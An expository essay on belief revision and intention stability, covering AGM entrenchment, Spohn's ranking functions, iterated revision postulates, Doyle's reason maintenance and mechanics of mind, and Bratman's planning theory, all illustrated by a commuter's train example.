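Her belief in an October timetable is the least entrenched. She thinks the 8:00 would probably still run if the timetable changed, so r is a little more entrenched than t. If r is false, the most likely reason is that a new timetable has dropped the train, which would make t false too, so "r or t" ranks no higher than r. Her trust in current timetables ranks highest.

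To accept what the board shows, she first gives up r. She keeps the conditional c if r < (r or c). Because r implies c, "r or c" is equivalent to c, which is more entrenched than r, so she keeps c. She would keep t only if r < (r or t), but r and "r or t" are equally entrenched, so she gives up t. She then adds the belief that the 8:00 isn't running. Together with c, this implies that the timetable is out of date, so she comes to believe that too.

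She would reach the opposite conclusion if her beliefs were ranked differently. If she had downloaded the timetable that morning, "r or t" might rank above r, and c might rank level with r. She would then keep t and give up c, concluding that even a train in a current timetable can be cancelled. The number of beliefs she loses doesn't affect the result in either case. Whether she keeps her beliefs about the evening trains depends on where statements such as "the 8:00 runs or there is a 5:10 home" rank, because K doesn't record that she learned about those trains from the timetable. Theories that derive entrenchment from recorded reasons can use the source of those beliefs directly.

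If "r or t" and c were both level with r, Mara would have to give up both t and c. Doyle (1990) objects to this built-in caution in *Rational Belief Revision*, arguing that an agent with two equally good ways to restore consistency could choose one, and sometimes has to. In his example, a man must choose between two doors, one with a beautiful woman behind it and the other with a tiger. Refusing to form an opinion means certain death, while a guess gives him a chance. AGM does not allow such a guess, because each contraction has exactly one result and a tie gives no reason to prefer either belief.

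### Why entrenchment is not probability

Together, Dominance and Conjunctiveness make "x and y" exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of x and y, so the order doesn't rank beliefs by how likely Mara thinks they are. Dominance alone would fit such a ranking, since a claim is never more probable than its consequences. But suppose Mara has ten equally entrenched beliefs, which are independent and each have a probability of 0.9. Their conjunction is as entrenched as each of them, though the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35.

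Minimality doesn't fit probability either. If Mara has no opinion about whether it will rain, "it will rain" ranks at the bottom of the order with "the moon is made of cheese", however different their probabilities. A general physical law may well be less probable than one careful measurement, since the law could fail in many ways. A physicist might still doubt the measurement first, because giving up the law would leave much else unexplained.

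### Can one order cover everything?

Gärdenfors's conditions require Mara to compare every pair of statements. Doyle doubts that anyone has enough information to do this. People prefer one belief to another because it is more recent, more specific, more probable or from a better source. Each criterion leaves some pairs unranked, and different criteria often rank the same pair in opposite orders.

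The criteria can be hard to combine because a majority vote among them may not produce a ranking. Suppose Mara can restore consistency by doubting the timetable, the conditional or the board. If she doubts older beliefs first, she will start with the conditional, then the timetable, then the board. If she goes by track record, she may start with the timetable, then the board, then the conditional. If she doubts beliefs with the narrowest scope first, she may start with the board, which concerns one train on one day, then the conditional, then the timetable. Two of the three criteria then favour doubting the conditional before the timetable, two favour the timetable before the board, and two favour the board before the conditional, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

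The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that every method of voting on more than two options has some defect of this kind. Doyle adapted the proof to beliefs, showing that no general method for combining partial criteria can do all of these things: accept any set of criteria, follow the criteria when they all agree, compare two options without regard to the others, keep any one criterion from always overriding the rest, and rank every pair that some criterion ranks. Mara can still order her criteria by hand and use the first one wherever it ranks the options. But she may have to reorder them whenever they produce a foolish result, and AGM takes the finished order as given.

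### Ranking functions

An entrenchment order shows which belief Mara would give up first, but not how much firmer one belief is than another. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn supplied numbers for this difference in a thesis he submitted in 1983. In *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, he names Gärdenfors's early work as the direct ancestor of these numbers and counts the economist G. L. S. Shackle's measure of potential surprise among the precursors.

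A ranking function κ assigns each possible world a whole number, or infinity, that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves it. At least one world must have rank 0. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. The agent believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief.

| World | Timetable | The 8:00 | Rank before the board | Rank after |
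|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | Runs | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Out of date | Runs | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Out of date | Doesn't run | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Current | Doesn't run | 5 | 3 |

The ranks in the "before" column produce the order Mara used above. The timetable is out of date in worlds 2 and 3, so she believes with firmness 1 that it is current. The train doesn't run in worlds 3 and 4, so she believes with firmness 2 that it runs. The conditional is false only in world 4, so it has firmness 5. "r or t" is false only in world 3, so it has firmness 2, the same as r.

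Spohn's rule for revision resembles Jeffrey conditioning, with subtraction in place of division. As *Belief Revision II Ranking Theory* (2013) sets it out, the rank of B given E is:

κ(B | E) = κ(B ∩ E) − κ(E)

New evidence changes the ranks of E and its negation, but leaves the ranks conditional on each of them unchanged. Let E be "the 8:00 doesn't run", and suppose that Mara looks at the board and comes to believe E with firmness 3. E should then have rank 0 and its negation rank 3. Before she looked, E had rank 2, so she subtracts 2 from the ranks of worlds 3 and 4, which gives 0 and 3. Its negation already had rank 0, so she only adds 3 to the ranks of worlds 1 and 2, which gives 3 and 4.

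Only world 3 now has rank 0, so Mara believes that the timetable is out of date and the train isn't running, as she did under AGM. But she also has a complete new set of ranks. She still believes the conditional, though its firmness has dropped from 5 to 3. If she finds out that the board was only being tested, she can undo the change exactly by giving "the 8:00 runs" rank 0 and its negation rank 2 again. But to use Spohn's rule, she has to put a number on how far she trusts the board.

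### How should the order itself change?

AGM has no counterpart to the table's last column. It takes Mara from one belief set to another, but doesn't provide the new entrenchment order she needs for her next revision. Yet her entrenchment order should sometimes change. In an example that Doyle takes from Gärdenfors, someone holds a belief firmly because an impeccable authority vouched for it. If the authority turns out to have lied about something else, the belief should become less entrenched, even if the person still holds it.

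In 1997, the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for repeated revision. In their theory, revision applies to the agent's whole state, which includes a set of beliefs and an order of worlds from most to least plausible. In the table, the agent learns p first and then q, K stands for the whole state, and "=" means that the resulting beliefs are the same.

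| Postulate | What it requires of the order when the agent learns p |
|---|---|
| If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves |
| If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves |
| If K * q contains p, then so does (K * p) * q | A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world stays more plausible |
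| If K * q does not contain ¬p, then neither does (K * p) * q | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world remains so |

The second postulate rules out amnesic revision, which satisfies the other three. But the four together still allow very different policies. Under Craig Boutilier's natural revision, Mara moves the most plausible p-worlds to the front and keeps the other worlds in their old order. Under lexicographic revision, she puts every p-world ahead of every ¬p-world. Under either policy, she considers world 3 the most plausible after reading the board. Suppose a guard now tells her that her timetable is current after all, which leaves only worlds 1 and 4.

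| Policy | Order of worlds after the board | What she believes after talking to the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | 3, 1, 2, 4 | The 8:00 runs |
| Lexicographic revision | 3, 4, 1, 2 | The 8:00 doesn't run |
| Spohn's rule, firmness 3 | 3, then 1 and 4 tied, then 2 | She has no opinion about the 8:00 |

With natural revision, Mara gives up what she read on the board as soon as she learns something that conflicts with her other conclusions. With lexicographic revision, she keeps it however strange the result. Jin and Thielscher think this suits only an agent with full confidence in its new evidence. With Spohn's rule, the answer depends on how firmly she believed the board. She would now believe that the train runs if that firmness was below 3, and that it doesn't if it was above 3.

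Darwiche and Pearl gave a counterexample to natural revision. You see a strange animal that looks like a bird, and as it comes closer you see that it is red. An expert then examines it and finds that it is a mammal. You should still believe that it is red, since its colour had nothing to do with its being a bird. Under natural revision, you have to give up that belief. Their four postulates permit natural revision, so they don't prevent this mistake.

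Jin and Thielscher therefore add a postulate called Independence: if K * q does not contain ¬p, then (K * p) * q contains p. Let p be "it is red" and q "it is not a bird". Before you saw the colour, learning that the animal was not a bird wouldn't have led you to believe that it wasn't red, so Independence requires you to go on believing that it is red. Independence handles this case well, but it doesn't help Mara choose between her three answers. Its condition isn't met, because before she read the board, learning that the timetable was current would have left her believing that the 8:00 runs.

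She needs a measure of how far to trust the board. Spohn represents this as a number. Nayak argues that when beliefs are revised repeatedly, new information should also come as an entrenchment order, so that evidence can vary in firmness as beliefs do.

Repeated revision becomes harder still when agents have beliefs about each other. If Mara reads the board while her colleague is at home, she should change her own belief about the train but still believe that he expects her on it. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the postulates to such cases, with planning by teams of robots and software agents in mind. They represent everyone's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, in one network of possible worlds. When one agent learns something, they copy part of the network and change that agent's links within the copy, so that the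 other agents' beliefs about the world stay the same. They prove that a multi-agent form of amnesic revision satisfies all their AGM postulates and all but one of their postulates for repeated revision, so the old weakness carries over to groups. They also construct a more refined operation and discuss the obstacles to satisfying every postulate for repeated revision at once.

### Revising attitudes other than beliefs

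AGM concerns beliefs, but much of it depends only on which items are consistent together and which follow from others. The logician Dana Scott defined information systems, which consist of a set of items, a list of its consistent finite subsets, and an entailment relation between those subsets and single items. The items needn't be sentences. Doyle had already used information systems as logics of mental states in his theory of self-government, and in 2013 he pointed out that they make AGM-style revision possible for any kind of attitude. Mara would give up her intention to catch the 8:00 in favor of her conflicting plan to be at the depot at eight, just as she would give up a belief that new information contradicts. Van Zee and colleagues have since written postulates specifically for intentions.

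Doyle worked out the case of preferences in more detail in 1990. Suppose Mara prefers the train to the car and the car to the bus. By transitivity, she also prefers the train to the bus. If she stops preferring the train to the bus, she has to give up one of the other two preferences, and an order of entrenchment among preferences could determine which. For example, she might keep her preference for the train over the car and give up her preference for the car over the bus.

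Some of AGM no longer holds when it is extended from beliefs to other attitudes. If Mara later comes to prefer the train to the bus again, nothing makes her prefer the car to the bus, so Recovery fails when transitivity is the only rule of entailment. With beliefs, she would have kept a conditional that restored the lost belief, but her preferences include no conditionals. They also include no "or", which the rule for keeping beliefs needs because it compares x with "x or y". There is no obvious attitude that consists of preferring the train to the car *or* intending to visit the depot. One can still find the largest sets of attitudes that don't entail the one to be removed, and choose among them. But the theorem that connects contraction to an entrenchment order relies on logical connectives that an information system need not have.

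Doyle also considered agents that make default assumptions, as Mara does when she assumes that the buses are running unless she believes there is a strike. If she stops believing there is a strike, she gains the belief that the buses are running, and Inclusion forbids gaining a belief by giving one up. Doyle proved that contraction can violate Inclusion and Closure for such agents, though it still satisfies Vacuity, Success and Extensionality.

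## Where does resistance to change come from, and can it be measured?

Mara can use a complete entrenchment order to work out which belief to give up at the station, but she has to supply the order herself. Doyle (2010), in *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change*, complains that theories of entrenchment don't explain why one belief ranks above another, or how the ranking changes as the agent learns. They therefore have little power to predict what anyone will give up. Spohn's ranks add numbers to the order, but Mara has to supply those too.

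Doyle explains resistance to change by how a mind is organised. An agent may be unable to lose some attitudes. It may hold others because of rules it has adopted about its own thinking, or because of particular reasons it has stored.

### Attitudes that belong to every state

In his theory of self-government, Doyle describes an agent's possible states with one of Dana Scott's information systems, in which some sets of attitudes entail others. If the empty set entails an attitude, that attitude belongs to every state, so no step of reasoning can remove it. In AGM, only logical truths are permanent in this way. Doyle lets the designer of an agent choose what entails what, so the agent can also have permanent attitudes that aren't logical truths, such as a belief that other people have minds or a desire to avoid pain.

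Harman pointed out that people find "if today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday" as obvious as the truths of logic, and most find it more obvious than many of those truths. Common sense also varies between cultures. Doyle concludes that if there are laws of thought, they are local rather than universal.

A fixed background explains only the most extreme resistance to change, because it allows no degrees of resistance. Mara's trust in current timetables is hard to shake, but she would lose it after a bad enough winter on the railway.

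### Laws of thought

Doyle calls certain intentions that an agent has about its own mind "laws of thought". They stay in force until the agent abandons them, and the agent can carry them out at once, without working out how. Mara's intention to drop off a parcel isn't a law of thought, because it concerns the outside world and ends when she has done it. Pascal's decision to believe in God does concern his own mind, but it is a single decision that takes thought to carry out.

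Suppose Mara has adopted the law "whenever I believe I have an early meeting, I will intend to set an alarm". The law, the belief that she has an early meeting, and the intention to set an alarm are three attitudes, each of which she can have or lack, so there are eight possible combinations. The model rules out only the law and the belief without the intention, because that state would break a law it contains. Mara can still have the belief alone, since a law applies only to states that contain it.

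If she holds all three attitudes, she can't drop the intention without also dropping her belief in the meeting or repealing the law. The law therefore makes her intention harder to drop, though not impossible. If a designer made the law part of the fixed background, she couldn't repeal it, and only three of the eight combinations would remain.

Doyle compares laws of thought to constitutions, charters and regulations, which differ mainly in who makes them and how hard they are to change. He allows an agent to amend even the laws it started with. If Mara's law is hard to repeal, that explains why her intention is hard to drop, but we still need to explain why the law is hard to repeal.

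### How a program keeps track of its reasons

Artificial intelligence programs often use laws of thought that have the form "A without B gives C", where A, B and C are sets of attitudes. These are recorded reasons. If X is the set of attitudes the agent holds, the reason requires that:

if A ⊆ X and B ∩ X = ∅, then C ⊆ X

In Doyle's example, an agent that believes Sasha is a bird, and doesn't believe that Sasha cannot fly, comes to believe that Sasha can fly. The agent only has to check which beliefs it holds, which is much easier than proving that Sasha's flying is consistent with everything else it believes.

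A reason maintenance system is a program that stores such reasons and works out which attitudes the agent should hold. Doyle described an early one in 1979. The program labels each attitude "In" if the agent holds it and "Out" if it doesn't. An attitude must be In if it is the conclusion of a reason whose conditions are met, and Out otherwise. Doyle's program also rejected circular support. If Mara believed that the café was open because the station was, and that the station was open because the café was, the program would label both beliefs Out unless it had another reason for one of them.

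Suppose Mara's memory contains these reasons:

| If she holds | and does not hold | then she holds |
|---|---|---|
| – | A new timetable has come out | Her timetable is current |
| Her timetable is current | – | The 8:00 runs |
| Her timetable is current | – | There is a 5:10 train home |
| Her timetable is current | – | There is a 6:10 train home |
| – | – | Her colleague goes home on the 5:10 |
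| Her colleague goes home on the 5:10 | – | There is a 5:10 train home |

Every belief in the last column is In. "A new timetable has come out" is Out, because she has no reason for it.

At the station, the departure board lists no 8:00 train. To remove the belief that the 8:00 runs, the program looks up the reason for it, which is the belief that Mara's timetable is current. That belief is an assumption, which Mara holds only because she doesn't believe a new timetable has come out. The program therefore records a reason to believe that one has, and "her timetable is current" goes Out.

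The program then checks everything that depended on the timetable. The beliefs in the 8:00 and the 6:10 have no other support, so they go Out. The belief in the 5:10 stays In, because Mara also knows about that train from her colleague. Whether she keeps each belief about the evening trains depends only on how she came to hold it, which AGM doesn't record.

Programmers call this method of tracing support dependency-directed backtracking. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman used it in a program that analysed electrical circuits. The method may need several rounds to remove a belief. If a neighbour had also told Mara that the 8:00 was running, the belief would remain after the program rejected the timetable, and the program would have to find a reason to reject the neighbour's word too. A belief with many independent reasons is hard to remove because the agent has to reject all of them.

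### From reasons to a rough order

Doyle derives a rough entrenchment order from these connections. Base reasons, which the agent has simply stored, are at level 0. The level of any other attitude is the number of reasons in the shortest chain leading to it. "Her timetable is current" is at level 1, and the beliefs about the three trains are at level 2. If Mara intends to take the 8:00 because she believes it runs, that intention is at level 3.

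Roughly, an attitude is more entrenched if it is closer to the base or has more than one derivation. The timetable belief is therefore more entrenched than the beliefs about trains, and the 5:10 more than the 6:10. When the program traces a belief back through several assumptions, it gives up one of those nearest the belief, because less is likely to depend on them than on those further back.

This also explains how an order can change as beliefs gain or lose reasons. Each new reason can shorten a chain or provide another one. When Gärdenfors's impeccable authority turns out to have lied, a belief that has a second reason stays In, but it is easier to remove because only that reason now supports it.

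Doyle acknowledges that levels leave many comparisons open. All base reasons tie at level 0, and two beliefs at the same level may be unrelated. The same reasons may also allow several states, and a belief's level may differ between them. Doyle uses preferences among assumptions to settle some of these cases, so part of the order must come from something other than the chains of reasons.

Depth is also a poor guide to how good an agent's grounds are. A theorem that takes fifty steps to prove is at level 50, but a mathematician may be surer of it than of a rumour at level 1. The rule about the nearest assumption can go wrong too. Suppose Mara's reason for expecting the 8:00 has an exception, "unless it is cancelled today". The assumption that it isn't cancelled is nearer than the one about the timetable, so the program would conclude that the 8:00 is cancelled today and keep using a timetable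 from October, which is much the same mistake Mara made by counting changes.

She can avoid the mistake by recording the timetable's date and the fact that the railway changes timetables in December. In January, she then has a reason to believe that a new timetable has been published, so her belief in the old one goes Out before she leaves home.

### Could the order come first?

Gärdenfors suggested inferring an agent's reasons from its entrenchment order, rather than the order from the reasons. In the simplest version that Doyle gives, x is the only reason for y if the agent believes both and "x or y" is no more entrenched than x. The agent then gives up y whenever it gives up x.

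This test can detect that someone gives up one belief along with another, but not which belief supported the other. At the station, Mara ranked "the 8:00 runs or the timetable is current" level with "the 8:00 runs", so when she stopped believing that the train runs, she also stopped believing that the timetable is current. By this test, her belief about the train was her reason for trusting the timetable, although she had inferred from the timetable that the train runs.

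The computer scientist Alvaro del Val later proved that theories based on reasons and theories based on an entrenchment order are equivalent under four conditions:

- Reasons are ordinary beliefs, so none has an exception such as "unless a new timetable has come out".
- The agent believes all the logical consequences of its reasons, and reaches its conclusions only by deduction.
- Logically equivalent conclusions rest on exactly the same base beliefs.
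- The base beliefs already have an entrenchment order.

Doyle argues that realistic minds don't meet these conditions. A computer stores a finite number of sentences, and a brain has a finite number of neurons, each with relatively few connections, so neither can draw every consequence of what it contains. Everyday reasoning also relies on exceptions. Mara could accept a claim from her timetable and a differently worded claim from her neighbour without noticing that the two are equivalent. Doyle grants that the proof supports both Gärdenfors's position and his own, but says it does so only by leaving out most of what matters in realistic belief revision.

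The fourth condition limits the result even for an ideal reasoner. The proof extends the order of the base beliefs to all the others, but it doesn't explain where that order came from.

### Effort as mechanical work

Neither levels nor an entrenchment order can show that one change is twice as hard as another. A programmer could time the changes, but Doyle objects that the result would depend on the algorithm and the computer. He looked for a measure in mechanics instead. His 2006 book *Extending Mechanics to Minds* starts from modern axioms of mechanics, due mainly to the mathematician Walter Noll, and removes the assumption that space and time are continuous. The remaining concepts can then apply to a reason maintenance system.

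| Mechanics | Reason maintenance system | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | The base reasons in memory | m |
| Position | The attitudes that are In | x |
| Velocity | The attitudes that have just changed | ẋ |
| Force | A change in the base reasons, in the velocity, or in both | (ṁ, ẍ) |

Position is a list with a 1 for every attitude that is In and a 0 for every attitude that is Out. Entries are added modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and making the same change twice undoes it. Velocity is the difference between one position and the next.

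Physicists calculate power, the rate of doing work, by multiplying force by velocity. Doyle's version for a single step of reasoning is:

Pₜ = |ṁₜ| + |ẋₜ₊₁| − |ẋₜ₊₁ẋₜ|

The bars mean "count the 1s". The first term is the number of base reasons the agent adds or removes, and the second is the number of attitudes it changes. The third is the number of those attitudes that also changed in the previous step. Doyle drops the third term for deliberate reasoning, since drawing a conclusion and immediately retracting it would be pointless. The effort of a deliberate step is then the number of changes in memory plus the number of changes in attitudes.

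Suppose Mara intends to take the 8:00 train and hears on the radio that the train drivers are on strike. She stores this as a base reason and comes to believe there is a strike. Her stored rule for strikes adds an intention to drive and removes her belief that the 8:00 runs and her intention to take it.

| Step | Changes in memory | Changes in attitudes | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns of the strike | 1 | 1 | 2 |
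| She applies her rule | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Work depends on the sequence of changes as well as the attitudes the agent ends up with. If Mara had first decided to take the bus and changed her mind a few steps later, the total would be 7, although she would end up with the same attitudes. Doyle makes the same point about distraction, which takes effort both when the agent is distracted and when it returns to what it was thinking about.

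The measure also quantifies entrenchment. If a belief rests on one base reason and nothing else depends on it, removing the belief and its reason takes an effort of 2. If it rests on five independent base reasons, removing it takes an effort of 6. Every other attitude removed along with it adds at least 1.

But the count covers only the changes. Doyle points out that it leaves out the effort of searching for an inference, checking whether a rule applies and choosing between alternatives, unless the agent does these things by further steps of reasoning. If Mara lies awake for two hours and then drops one intention, the count may be 1.

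The term that Doyle drops has an odd effect when it applies. If Mara forms an intention and abandons it at the next step, the second and third terms cancel, so by this measure abandoning it takes no effort. People do blurt out decisions and immediately take them back, but it isn't obvious that this is effortless.

### Inertia and elastic resistance

In physics, a body's velocity stays the same unless a force acts on it. The same law holds in Doyle's model. If a force makes Mara adopt a belief and no other force acts, her velocity stays the same, so the same change happens again at the next instant and she loses the belief.

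| Instant | No further force | A second force stops the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Out | Out |
| 1 | In | In |
| 2 | Out | In |
| 3 | In | In |

Doyle interprets the alternation as uncertainty about beliefs the agent has only just changed. To describe ordinary reasoning, he adds a second force, resembling friction, which brings the velocity back to zero. This force adds nothing to the total effort, because the velocity is zero after it acts. The friction keeps Mara's new belief in place, since without it inertia would make her lose the belief again.

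People usually use "mental inertia" to mean resistance to changing one's mind. Doyle (2000), in *Matter, Mind and Mechanics*, cites the saying that the more you know, the harder it is to change your mind, and interprets it as a relation between mass and the force needed for a given change. Doyle (2008), in *Cognitive Mechanics*, likewise writes that mass limits the motion a given force can produce.

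Doyle's worked model doesn't contain this relation. In physics, momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, so doubling a body's mass doubles the force needed to give it the same acceleration. In his model, momentum is the pair of mass and velocity, (m, ẋ), not their product. The force that adds one belief is therefore the same size whether Mara has ten stored reasons or ten thousand. The effort formula includes changes in mass but not mass itself.

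Knowledge can still slow Mara down in another way. A large change usually takes many small steps, as the system relabels one attitude after another until it settles. Doyle points out that this can take longer as the agent accumulates reasons, because each revision may involve more of them. This fits the saying, but the effect depends on how the reasons connect, so ten thousand reasons about cookery shouldn't make it harder for her to change her mind about trains.

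Doyle also describes a more active form of resistance, which he compares to elasticity. Recorded reasons can restore an attitude, much as a stretched spring pulls back towards its original shape. Suppose Mara's reason for expecting the 8:00 to run lists a strike as an exception. While she believes there is a strike, her belief that the 8:00 runs is Out, but the reason for it is still in memory. If she learns that the drivers have called off the strike, the belief comes back without any new evidence about the 8:00. Alternative support is also elastic, since it keeps a belief In when the agent removes the reason it had been relying on.

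A mind may not return to its earlier state after a disturbance ends. Suppose Mara's intentions follow two rules. If the 8:00 train is running, she intends to take it unless she intends to drive, and she intends to drive unless she intends to take the train. When the train is running, either intention is stable. Before the strike, she intended to take the train. The strike removes that intention, and the second rule gives her an intention to drive. After the strike, she again believes that the train is running, but her intention to drive now blocks the first rule, so she will keep driving unless something else changes.

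Doyle calls this plasticity, after materials that stay bent. It plausibly explains how a brief disruption can produce a lasting habit, even if Mara likes driving no more than she did before.

### Does the count depend on how one divides up attitudes?

Mara's total of 5 includes one belief about the 8:00 train. Suppose her memory instead contains three separate beliefs: that the train leaves on time, that it stops at her station and that it reaches the next town. The strike then removes all three, and her total rises to 7, although she has changed her mind about the same things.

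How we divide up her beliefs can also affect which of two changes counts as harder. If her confidence in the 8:00 train counts as one belief, losing it is a smaller change than giving up two unrelated beliefs, that the milk is fresh and that the corner shop is open. If it counts as three, losing it is the larger change. By contrast, converting metres to feet never reverses a comparison of distances, because it multiplies every distance by the same number.

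Doyle acknowledges that measures of effort depend on how one represents the agent's states. He also shows that the choice of foundations can depend on the agent's goals. One can define a triangle by its three angles and prove that it has three sides, or do the reverse. Mathematicians often turn a useful theorem into an axiom and then derive the old axioms from it. This changes which beliefs are close to the foundations, though the mathematicians still accept the same statements.

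The simple count also fails for AGM's ideal agents, because they hold infinitely many restatements of each belief, such as "it is not false that the 8:00 runs". Doyle notes that infinite sets of conclusions would need a different measure of size.

For a given program, the count is still well defined, because its memory has definite entries. But two programs could give the same answers to every question and need different amounts of effort to change their attitudes. The problem is worse for people, because nobody knows what the entries in their memory are.

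### Is "force" more than a metaphor here?

Doyle argues that a mind that satisfies the axioms of mechanics is a mechanical system. Terms such as "force" then describe it literally, whereas people who speak of forcing themselves to concentrate often use the word as a metaphor. Doyle appeals to the mathematician David Hilbert, who held that mathematical terms have no definite meaning apart from the axioms that relate them. On this view, anything that satisfies the axioms for mass and force has mass and force, whether or not it is made of matter.

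Doyle's model has equivalents of bodies, space and motion, and he contrasts it with earlier attempts at a mechanics of the mind. In the nineteenth century, Johann Friedrich Herbart calculated the forces that conflicting ideas exert on each other, but his theory had no bodies, space or motion to give those forces a mechanical meaning.

The reply works well for reason maintenance systems, but Doyle had to change the axioms to include them. He considers the changes minor. His argument about continuity is good, because people understood motion long before mathematicians had a theory of continuity, and clockwork moves in discrete steps. The change to momentum is harder to call minor, because it removes the link between mass and the force needed to accelerate a body. The effort formula also counts changes in memory without multiplying them by a velocity. Including these changes seems to be more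 a decision about what effort should cover than a consequence of the physics.

It is also unclear how much satisfying the axioms tells us about a system. Doyle notes that one can describe simple models of computation, such as Turing machines, mechanically by treating the machine's entire state as its mass and giving it a constant velocity. Every change of state then results from a force on the mass. If any computation can be described this way, we learn little about a mind from the fact that it can be too. Doyle makes a similar criticism of economists who borrowed the idea of potential energy, since almost any theory could be put in that form.

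Doyle can answer that physics works the same way. The general laws of motion don't specify how rubber stretches, so physicists add special laws for each material. He thinks of different kinds of mind as different materials, each with its own special laws. The mechanical theory of any particular mind would then be only as good as its account of which reasons that mind stores and what they do.

### Has anyone tested it?

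Doyle illustrated the measure in 2013 with a highly simplified reasoner and reported no experiments on people or programs. In 2000, he had listed experimental questions among the open problems. In his 2006 book, he expected the main immediate benefit to be opening long-standing questions about the mind to mathematical study, rather than answering them soon. Costello and McCarthy (2006) published a two-page review of the book, *Jon Doyle, Extending Mechanics to Minds*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

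A programmer could easily make a reason maintenance system log its changes and add them up. But the total would be the effort by definition, so a test would need an independent measure of difficulty to compare it with. Doyle rejects running time, the obvious candidate, because it varies with the algorithm.

Doyle proposes that when people accept a change, they should be more likely to accommodate it in ways that take less effort. A researcher could ask people for their reasons for a belief, argue against those reasons one at a time, and record when each person gives the belief up. Doyle doesn't address how to find out what a particular person believes, though he thinks methods from decision analysis and social psychology could be adapted for the purpose.

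To gain support over a Bayesian account, the mechanical theory would need to predict correctly how much resistance people show. Finding that people with more reasons kept a belief longer wouldn't be enough, since a Bayesian would expect the same of anyone with more evidence. By Doyle's count, a belief with five independent reasons should take three times as much effort to remove as a belief with one (6 against 2), even if the single reason is much better evidence than the five together.

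## How firmly should an agent hold its intentions?

Mara can use Doyle's measure to count the changes she would make in dropping an intention, but not to decide whether she ought to drop it. She can't use expected utility to decide this either, because the calculation leaves out what she has already decided. So why shouldn't she recalculate whenever she likes, and change her plan whenever the answer changes?

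### Why an agent with little time needs stable intentions

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding in advance. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act. They also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities. Mara decides in the evening because she will be busy getting ready at half past seven, and because her colleague needs to know which train to meet.

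Her intention gives her details to work out, but it also removes options, so she doesn't have to consider breakfast with a neighbour at eight. She uses her desires only to choose among the remaining options, such as walking or taking a bus to the station. This doesn't reduce her deliberation if she keeps going back to the choice between train and car, because each time she would also have to rethink the alarm, the walk and the arrangement with her colleague.

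Bratman concludes that it is often reasonable for agents to act on an intention that they would reasonably have dropped if they had reconsidered it. This depends on what the agent has learned since forming the intention. If Mara finds out that she can't catch the 8:00 train, she has to reconsider, since nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they can't do. If she discovers another advantage of the train, she doesn't need to reconsider. The interesting cases lie in between, when the ticket costs more than she expected or a new option appears.

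Say a neighbour offers her a lift as she is leaving for the station. The train is worth 9 to her, and if she thought it through, she would value the lift at 9.5. But to think it through she would have to ask when the neighbour is leaving, ring her colleague and find out whether she can return her ticket, and that effort would take 1 off whatever she gained. She would change her mind if she reconsidered, but she would end up 0.5 worse off. If the lift were worth 12, she would gain 3 by switching, and reconsidering would be worth the effort.

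Mara can't tell whether the lift is worth 9.5 or 12 without doing much of the thinking she hoped to avoid. Bratman points out that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, including habits of noticing some problems and ignoring others, and he proposes judging these habits by their long-run effects. As an invented example, suppose something unexpected comes up on each of 100 trips. Reconsidering always lowers the value of Mara's trip by 1, and on 10 of the trips it would lead her to a plan worth 4 more.

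| Habit | Times she reconsiders | Times it helps | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reconsider | 100 | 10 | 40 − 100 = −60 |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconsider only after a big surprise | 20 | 8 | 32 − 20 = 12 |

The third habit is the best of these, though on two trips it makes her keep a plan she would have done better to rethink. Bratman considers her reasonable even on those two trips, because she acted from a reasonable habit. He calls this a two-tier view, in which consequences justify the habit and the habit justifies what she does on a particular morning.

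The need to coordinate justifies firmer habits than the table alone would. People who know Mara rarely changes her plans will be more willing to make plans with her. She will also be more willing to start a long project, such as writing a book, if she can trust herself not to treat every difficulty as an excuse to stop. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given one's present beliefs. Bratman finds the comparison misleading because it suggests an intention loses all its authority once those beliefs change.

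### Can a plan give an agent a reason to carry it out?

If Mara has no reason to buy a hat, deciding to buy one doesn't give her a reason. If it did, she could make any pointless act something she ought to do by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection, and Bratman raised it in 1987 against the idea that intentions are reasons.

Bratman's own view avoids this problem. Mara's intention to take the train provides what he calls a framework reason. This reason affects which options she should consider, but it doesn't raise the train's value to her from 9 to 10. Such reasons get their force from how much the whole practice of planning helps her get what she rationally wants.

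Other philosophers give intentions a larger role. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, lists Schroeder and Korsgaard among those who think that intending an end gives one a reason to take the means to it. Scanlon and Chang think an intention matters only when it breaks a tie, as when Mara picks the 8:00 over an equally good 8:10. Brunero offers a new version of the bootstrapping objection that is meant to defeat both views. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version of the objection fails.

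Bratman's view has more trouble when Mara can see that a plan is no longer worth carrying out. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had found a similar difficulty in rule utilitarianism, which justifies moral rules by their consequences and then judges acts by the rules. Suppose you made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would now have the best consequences. Keeping it because promise-keeping generally has good consequences would be, in Smart's phrase, "superstitious rule-worship". Mara's habits are likewise justified only by their results, so it is unclear why she should follow one when she can see that it will leave her worse off.

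Bratman answers that she shouldn't. If it is obvious to her that she would change her plan and that the change is worth the trouble, she has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. Her habits apply only when this isn't obvious. She was reasonable on the two trips when she wrongly kept her plan, because she hadn't noticed how much she stood to gain.

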